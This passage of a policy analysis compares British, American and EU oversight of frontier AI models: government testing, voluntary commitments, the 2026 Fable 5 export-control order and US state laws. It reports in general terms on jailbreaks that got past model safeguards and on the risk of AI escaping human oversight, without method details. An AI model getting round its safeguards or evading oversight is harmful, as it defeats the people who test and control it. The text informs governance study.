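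In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Some people feared the new name meant that Britain was losing interest in safety. But the institute continued to work on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so the change mattered more to those who had hoped it would also study discrimination.

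### How AISI tests a model

AISI gets access to models through agreements and working relationships with their developers. Companies typically let AISI staff use a new model before its public release. In return, the institute offers the expertise of its weapons and cybersecurity specialists, and it can draw on classified knowledge that private companies lack.

The testers use separate tests to check whether a model can do something dangerous and whether its safeguards would stop it. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still contain a lot of information about them, which someone could extract by getting around the refusals. So developers have sometimes given AISI a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, to show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The testers then attack the normal version to see how hard its safeguards are to break.

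The institute can test some abilities automatically by running a large set of questions or tasks and scoring the answers. For others, it gives the model tools and a longer job, such as breaking into a mock computer network. It also runs "uplift" studies, in which one group of volunteers tries a task with the model's help and another tries it with only ordinary internet access. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model adds. These studies are slower and more expensive than question sets, but they come closer to what a government needs to know, because a model can pass a biology exam without being much use to someone working in a laboratory.

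AISI publishes only part of its findings. It withholds details that could help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets, and it keeps some of its methods private so that developers can't train their models to pass. It has, however, released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave combined results for more than thirty models. On average, the models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute's testers had also found a "universal jailbreak" for every system they examined, meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But the safeguards were improving. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find such a method for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than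 seven hours.

Some evidence suggests that the testing changes what companies do. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that AISI had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had restructured part of its defences because of one jailbreak that government testers found. Both companies have an interest in looking cooperative, but they gain little from inventing specific flaws.

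AISI does not certify models as safe. If it publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders usually can't tell whether it found nothing alarming, found something it won't discuss, or never saw the model before release.

Access has also varied. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had given anything close to that access. But by the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release. In the autumn of 2026, ministers had to secure access again. Narayan told Parliament that the talks had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York.

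### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Britain also relies on companies' public promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted, sixteen companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models, to be open about how they did so, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It called the release experimental and published no model card, the document where developers normally describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Within days anyone could use the model for free. A short card followed in mid-April, and a fuller one at the end of the month. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether AISI was one of them.

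In August, Time reported that sixty British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful models, organised the letter. The signatories wrote that the release set a dangerous precedent. Google replied that it was honouring the Seoul commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI.

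The commitments set no deadline for publishing anything, so neither side could win this argument. They also allowed companies to hold back information that was commercially sensitive or could increase risk, and to share the fuller details with "their respective home governments", which for Google meant the US government. The parliamentarians had a good case that publishing safety information weeks after release defeated the purpose, but no British body was responsible for deciding whether they were right, and Google faced no penalty if they were.

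Nobody showed that the delay of a few weeks had harmed anyone, but the promise was a fairly easy one to keep. In a serious case, keeping a voluntary commitment could mean holding back a profitable model while a competitor releases one, which would cost a company much more than publishing a document on time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, Google would now normally have to send its safety report to the AI Office before such a release, though the public might still have to wait to see it.

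### What became of Labour's promise?

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in that July's King's Speech, which set out its plans for Parliament, but it did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the developers' voluntary agreements binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers.

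No bill appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the new Trump administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. By June they were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and a further delay of a year. Copyright was already the subject of a bitter dispute between AI companies and British musicians, writers and film-makers. Adding it made a short bill about a few developers much harder to pass.

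Rough reports that, as of October 2026, the government had still not introduced the kind of legislation it promised. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated material, but it had not used them.

Pressure on ministers grew over the summer, as AI agents attacked government systems in several countries and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning of human extinction. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, told the Labour conference that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to work towards a global code on AI. At the same conference the AI minister argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), his reasons were that the country lacked the power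 supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

This is a weak argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister had overstated the law. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer probably hasn't committed a crime. British copyright law also does little to restrict training done abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that any had taken place in the UK.

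Even a ban with no loopholes on training AI models in Britain would do little for British safety. The models that worry ministers come from California and China, and people in Britain could still use them.

### The October 2026 measures

On 12 October the government announced a package of measures that needed no new AI law. The most concrete was an urgent expansion of its work using advanced AI to find and deal with weaknesses in government software. In two pilot programmes, officials had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of code across eighteen departments. Narayan also announced plans for a team to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and work on ways to verify developers' claims, including through computer hardware. A taskforce under Lord Vallance, the science minister and former chief scientific adviser, leads the wider effort and reports to the prime minister.

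The response team is a sensible idea, because if an agent copies itself between machines or attacks several organisations at once, somebody has to work out quickly whose agent it is and how to stop it. But most of the package consisted of promises to draw up plans. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the pledges went far enough, and they changed nothing for developers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the minister told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but a company that ignored this would have broken no British law.

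The minister also said in that announcement that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and he pointed to a bill already before Parliament.

### The clause in the cybersecurity bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services such as electricity, drinking water and hospitals, and the companies they depend on, including data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computer systems. A regulated organisation would have 24 hours to give first notice of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would also have to report some incidents that had not yet disrupted anything. These deadlines are shorter than those in the EU's Code of Practice, but they apply to the organisation that runs the service. The developer of an AI model involved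 in the incident would not automatically have to report anything.

For most of the bill's passage, it was unclear how far it applied to AI. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers proposals up to mid-August, includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, to add "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates. She wanted to make ministers say whether chatbots and large language models were already included.

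Other parliamentarians wanted the government to have emergency powers over AI. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, from June, would have allowed it to take "last-resort" powers in an emergency. Its sponsors were concerned about threats including cyberattacks by autonomous systems and AI that escapes human oversight. Peers took up the idea of a "kill switch" in September, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, which also reports the objection that Britain would still depend on foreign technology. Ministers could order a British data centre to shut down, but many of the models that British people use run on computers abroad.

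The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Ministers present it as a tool for investigating incidents. Telecompaper reports that they will set out the details in secondary legislation (rules made under powers in an Act) after consulting industry. A related commitment limits the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

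Smith reads the amendment as a general power to inspect and test AI companies, and adds that the government could order developers to run tests themselves and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The amendment would reach foreign developers through the bill's rules on "critical suppliers", the companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. For example, if an electricity company uses an AI model to help manage its network, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier even if it has no other business in Britain. Smith thinks the developer of an open-weight model could also count as one if somebody else has built the model into a product.

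The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than they look. If an AI agent cut off part of the electricity supply, an investigator would want the developer's records, access to the model, and perhaps new tests to reproduce the failure. A power to investigate incidents properly would therefore give officials considerable power over developers. If they could use it before anything had gone wrong, Britain would have something close to the EU's right to evaluate models, at least for models used in essential services. If they had to wait for an incident, the power would help them learn lessons but would not give AISI access to models before release. The secondary legislation will probably settle much of this, so Parliament is being asked to approve the power before it knows how ministers will use it.

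Even the broad reading leaves gaps. The critical-supplier route depends on who uses a model, so it would be awkward to apply to one still inside a laboratory, where several of the summer's incidents began. An open-weight developer in China might have no contract with the British company that uses its model, and no office or money in Britain for a regulator to pursue. The large American developers are easier to reach because they have staff and customers in Britain.

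Smith also objected that the government had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, when it would likely get only one day's debate. This is a fair complaint, given the size of the power. Parliament has had somewhat more time, since the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, but debates at this stage are usually short. The bill had not become law by early December. The Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter.

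### *Guardrails for growth*

While the bill was in its last stages, the Commons business committee made the fullest case so far for a British law on advanced AI. It opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that the MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards questioned AISI and senior officials. They agreed their report within a month and published it on 18 November.

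The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Comparing these gaps with the EU's rules is also a useful way to test how much a law on models achieves.

| Gap in Britain | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | None; each developer sets its own limits under the Code of Practice |
| No legal power to get access to models | The AI Office can demand access |
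| No independent check on safety claims | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Developers must address risks from development, but the Act exempts some research and testing |
| No duty to show evidence of safety before release | A report to the AI Office under the Code, normally before release |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Developers must report serious incidents |
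| No power to restrict or halt a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The duties on systemic risk also cover open-weight models, with no separate approval |
| Inadequate liability and redress | New product liability rules cover software; the Commission dropped a separate law on AI liability |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |

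EU law clearly fills three of the gaps: access, incident reporting and the power to stop a model. It fills most of the others only partly. The first gap is open in both Britain and the EU, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has gone further than EU legislators by calling for the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

This would be the hardest recommendation to carry out. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation can set limits on risk because engineers have decades of data on how reactors and aircraft fail. Nobody can yet calculate with similar confidence the chance that a new AI model will escape human control. A government could still set limits based on what a model can do, for example by requiring stronger safeguards for any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. AISI already has tests relevant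 to this.

The committee also proposed a regulator with the power to halt a model. AISI has much of the expertise for this, but if it became the regulator, companies may be less willing to show their problems to testers who can also punish them. A separate regulator could preserve AISI's relationships with companies, though it would have to rely on the institute's findings or hire people with the same scarce skills. A British order to halt would work best against a model that a company runs on its own servers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that foreign developers and open-weight models would be hard to control.

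Partly for this reason, it suggested that, besides a regulator, Britain may also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. The duty to prevent harm would resemble British health and safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable without listing every precaution. Such a duty can survive changes in technology better than a fixed threshold, but companies may not know what it requires until a regulator or court has decided some cases. The committee has asked for evidence on the convention, which it hopes Britain can secure during its G20 presidency.

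The MPs presented all this as a policy for growth, arguing that businesses and the public will not adopt AI they don't trust. The European Commission makes the same argument for the AI Act. The MPs also think Britain could export its skill in testing AI.

Ministers have not accepted the case for a general AI law, partly because the business secretary fears losing access to new models. But the government is asking Parliament for a power over AI companies in the cybersecurity bill. It seems to think that narrow powers in laws about other subjects are less likely to drive developers away than an AI act. A formal reply to the committee is due in January 2027, since departments normally have two months to answer.

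## How voluntary is the federal approach in the United States?

Like Britain, the United States has no national law on advanced AI models. The federal government relies on testing agreements with developers and, since the summer of 2026, on a voluntary framework. Yet in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and OpenAI held back a new model at officials' request. Developers can legally stay out of the framework, but they have to guess how the government would react.

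### Why Washington rejected European-style rules

Federal policy was briefly closer to Europe's. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence. Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. But models did not have to pass those tests, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release.

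President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also complained that European digital laws such as the GDPR were costly for smaller companies. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

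The administration turned these views into a programme in July 2025. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan also cites Vance's argument that heavy regulation would favour established companies. Garicano makes the same argument about the AI Act. The objection is weak for advanced models, in the United States as in Europe.

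The argument from competition with China is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't clearly favour leaving companies alone. If advanced models are strategic assets, a government has a reason to let companies build them quickly and a reason to control who can use them. Until the spring of 2026, the administration acted mostly on the first reason.

### What CAISI does

The Action Plan kept federal testing and gave much of the work on national security risks to CAISI, which the Biden administration had founded as an AI safety institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and described pre-release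 testing as a practical checkpoint that serious developers could hardly ignore.

CAISI is small for this job. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts more than forty evaluations, but only about thirty staff and $30 million in funding since 2024. By this estimate, CAISI's funding is roughly a tenth of AISI's spending.

The public also learns little from the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the early agreements did not provide for publishing results. CAISI did publish some evaluations, but in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The officials seem to have wanted the traditional national security agencies to take the lead.

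### The executive order of June 2026

The administration's approach began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. PPC Land reports that officials considered a draft with a 90-day review period for such models but shelved it in May. Trump signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June.

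Trump directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the officials to choose those partners. A bank or an electricity company might then use the model to find security flaws in its software before criminals could. The public would normally get the model after these partners.

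The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects military networks, uses a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models the framework covers. This is much narrower than the EU's Code of Practice, which also requires developers to consider biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wanted the government to cover other dangerous abilities and models that companies use only internally. As written, the framework might not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

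In section 3(c) of the order, Trump ruled out using the framework as a basis for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This convinced some readers, including the think tank CSIS, whose *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had considered licensing but still had little desire to regulate. That was a reasonable reading of the text, but it didn't hold up for long.

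### Anthropic's models disappear

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that used it for defence.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Rasser says Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The restriction covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security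 concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's version, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said the bypass could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed a few minor software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

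Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison with other models is fairly specific, and the government has published nothing comparable in reply. Officials could still have worried that a small bypass would lead someone to a larger one. That would be a reason to ask for a fix and more testing, but a much weaker reason to cut off hundreds of millions of people when other models offered similar help.

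The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and the two were in court over it. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the Commerce order. None of this proves that Commerce acted out of revenge, but that is hard to rule out without published reasons.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which became available to the public again the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.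 According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with the tests, computing power for federal research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It described these commitments partly as an extension of earlier work. But its main product had just come back from a government ban, so Anthropic was not in a strong position to refuse such requests.

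### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 at the end of June. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month but had not expected them to approve individual customers or limit the launch to about twenty partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI launched the model with those restrictions on 26 June. It said it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

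OpenAI was legally free to refuse this request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had started talking to the administration before Anthropic lost its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. But the stricter terms came after 12 June, and by then every developer knew what Commerce could do. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called "the green light" for a general release.

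### Is this a licensing system?

Several writers have concluded that the federal approach is no longer voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system, meaning one that exists in practice but not in law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's fuller account for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government decides what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because every later request carries the implied threat of a ban like the one on Anthropic's models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary system of licensing and approval.

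They are right in one narrow sense, because Commerce's letter to Anthropic explicitly imposed a licence requirement. It is less certain that every developer now needs approval. Conner relies mainly on one order and one request, made two weeks apart and before the framework existed.

The Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never issued one as broad as the Anthropic directive.

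The weak point is whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. This fits model weights well enough, but a person who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. One provision Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, yet Commerce restricted foreigners from all countries.

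Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing, because the regulations don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though someone can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

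Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework "facially plausible", since some of a model's answers, such as code for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. The administration also weakened its position in 2025 by repealing a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

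No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that depended on Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. When Trump signed the June order, a writer for Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block any compulsory permit scheme without a statute behind it, but an 18-day ban can achieve its purpose before a judge rules.

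The government has published no criteria that a developer could use to predict a decision. The NSA's threshold is classified, and Commerce has never explained how serious a bypass must be to justify pulling a model. Some secrecy makes sense, as it does for AISI's tests. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish a rough screen based on computing power or ability, as a writer for Tech Policy Press suggested. Developers would then at least know when to expect a review.

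By its own terms, Trump's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, concluded that developers have limited ability to challenge a finding that their model is covered. Their options are also limited under export control law, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

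**Transparency.** The administration said it had finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or which companies had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it had found thirty relevant records totalling sixty pages and would release none of them, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government is withholding partly on the grounds that it is classified.

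This secrecy makes Conner's warnings about abuse hard to test. In theory, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or delay a company's release to help a competitor. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

The federal approach fails most of these tests, so calling it "licensing" slightly overstates how formal it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence knows what to submit, how long the decision should take and where to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI faced something closer to an informal veto, with the terms settled in private conversations with cabinet officials.

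### How this compares with the EU's duties

A developer can read its EU obligations before it trains a model, and those obligations apply whether or not it has a good relationship with the officials in charge. American developers have no equivalent federal duties, but the federal government can issue them a binding order without warning.

The American government was stricter with OpenAI before a release than the EU would have been. A company that has sent its model report to the EU's AI Office does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model, but OpenAI waited for the American government's permission.

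Responsibility for checking models is also clearer in the EU, where it lies with the AI Office. In the American case, Amazon found the bypass, the Treasury secretary heard about it, Commerce issued the order and CAISI tested the repair. The NSA, which is supposed to decide which models are dangerous, has no obvious role in the published accounts.

A company can challenge the European Commission's fines and recalls at the EU's Court of Justice. The United States does not fine companies for declining a test, but Anthropic lost its worldwide business in two models within hours.

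Speed is the best argument for the American method. Commerce acted three days after the release, while the AI Office spent the autumn asking OpenAI and Anthropic for documents. If a model were about to cause a catastrophe, three days would be far better than three months. But Commerce seems to have acted quickly on a fairly minor problem, and it had no intermediate remedy ready. Rasser suggests a range of responses, from a repair and closer monitoring for a narrow bypass to an emergency order for an acute threat.

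The EU's system also leaves room for discretion, since the Commission decides when a risk is serious enough to justify a recall. The main difference is that the Commission has to base its decision on a published law, and a court can check whether it did.

### What Congress might do

People who disagree about the June order still tend to want Congress to replace it with something more orderly. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure and court review. Rasser wants an independent agency, built around CAISI, that would examine advanced models for 30 days before release. It could also investigate an urgent threat within 72 hours and impose a temporary order, but would have to give written reasons within 30 days. This would be a real licensing system and would bring delays and costs, though Rasser expects much of the review to run alongside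 tests that companies already do.

Several bills address parts of the problem. The draft Great American AI Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests from frontier developers. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. The drafts of the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, released by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also include "independent verification organisations", private auditors that would check whether a model was safe enough. The think tank Third Way considers using these organisations one of the two strongest options, along with sending models through CAISI. Private auditors could expand faster than a federal agency with thirty staff, but they might be lenient with the companies that pay them.

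Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. One concern is that evaluators would not need a licence. This would let more organisations enter a field short of skilled people, but a developer could also look for the least demanding evaluator.

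To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. On the published evidence, Commerce could not have met that standard in June, so the draft would have protected Anthropic from the order that shut down Fable 5. The draft might also protect a model likely to cause a disaster eventually but not soon, or one whose dangers nobody could yet prove. Under EU law, by contrast, the Commission can restrict a model first, and the developer then has to go to court to challenge the restriction.

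Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. A hearing before a judge would meet that description, but it would give the government much less power than it had just used.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording matters because the only American laws that place safety duties specifically on developers of advanced models are state laws.

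## How close do American state laws come to the EU's rules?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on advanced AI models. Like the EU, they require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. But the state laws cover fewer models and fewer kinds of harm, carry far smaller fines, and don't let a state order a developer to withdraw a model. Republicans in Washington have been trying to override such laws since 2025, so far without success.

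### Why the states went first

Congress has debated advanced AI since 2023 without passing a law on it. States can regulate businesses without its permission, and several leading developers are based in California. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, he defended the state's role in AI policy "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

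California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much tougher. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, cites experts who said that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

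Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report became the basis for a new bill, SB 53. Analysts for the California State Assembly described its approach as "very light-touch", with transparency as the main tool. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 largely turns developers' existing promises into legal duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes in its opening findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which British parliamentarians complained about, illustrates this problem. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. Google would break the law if it repeated the Gemini release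 today with a model above California's threshold.

### What the three laws require

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do when they find one, how they protect a model's weights, and how they manage the risks of using a model internally.

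The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

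The company sets its own limits, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice. A developer could comply more easily with a weak plan than a strict one, which might discourage companies from promising much. The main safeguard is publication, which lets outsiders compare the plans and complain about the weak ones.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It dropped the ban on risky releases. It also dropped the requirements for outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law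 After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The remaining provisions are close to SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also creates an office for AI developers within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The developers fund the office, and it can add reporting requirements without new legislation. If it hires capable staff, New York could have the most active regulator of the three states.

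Illinois went further than California by requiring independent audits. Its SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

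The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the company complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. It does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether it is safe, so an auditor could approve a company that followed a poor plan. But the audit should catch a company that skips a promised test to meet a launch date, which outsiders would otherwise have trouble discovering.

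New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, releasing or operating an advanced model in the state until they file a disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, and neither law gives officials grounds to reject a model as unsafe, so the requirement falls short of licensing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

All three laws treat smaller companies leniently. A developer with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must report serious incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

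### The duties side by side

The EU column below covers models with systemic risk and includes the voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
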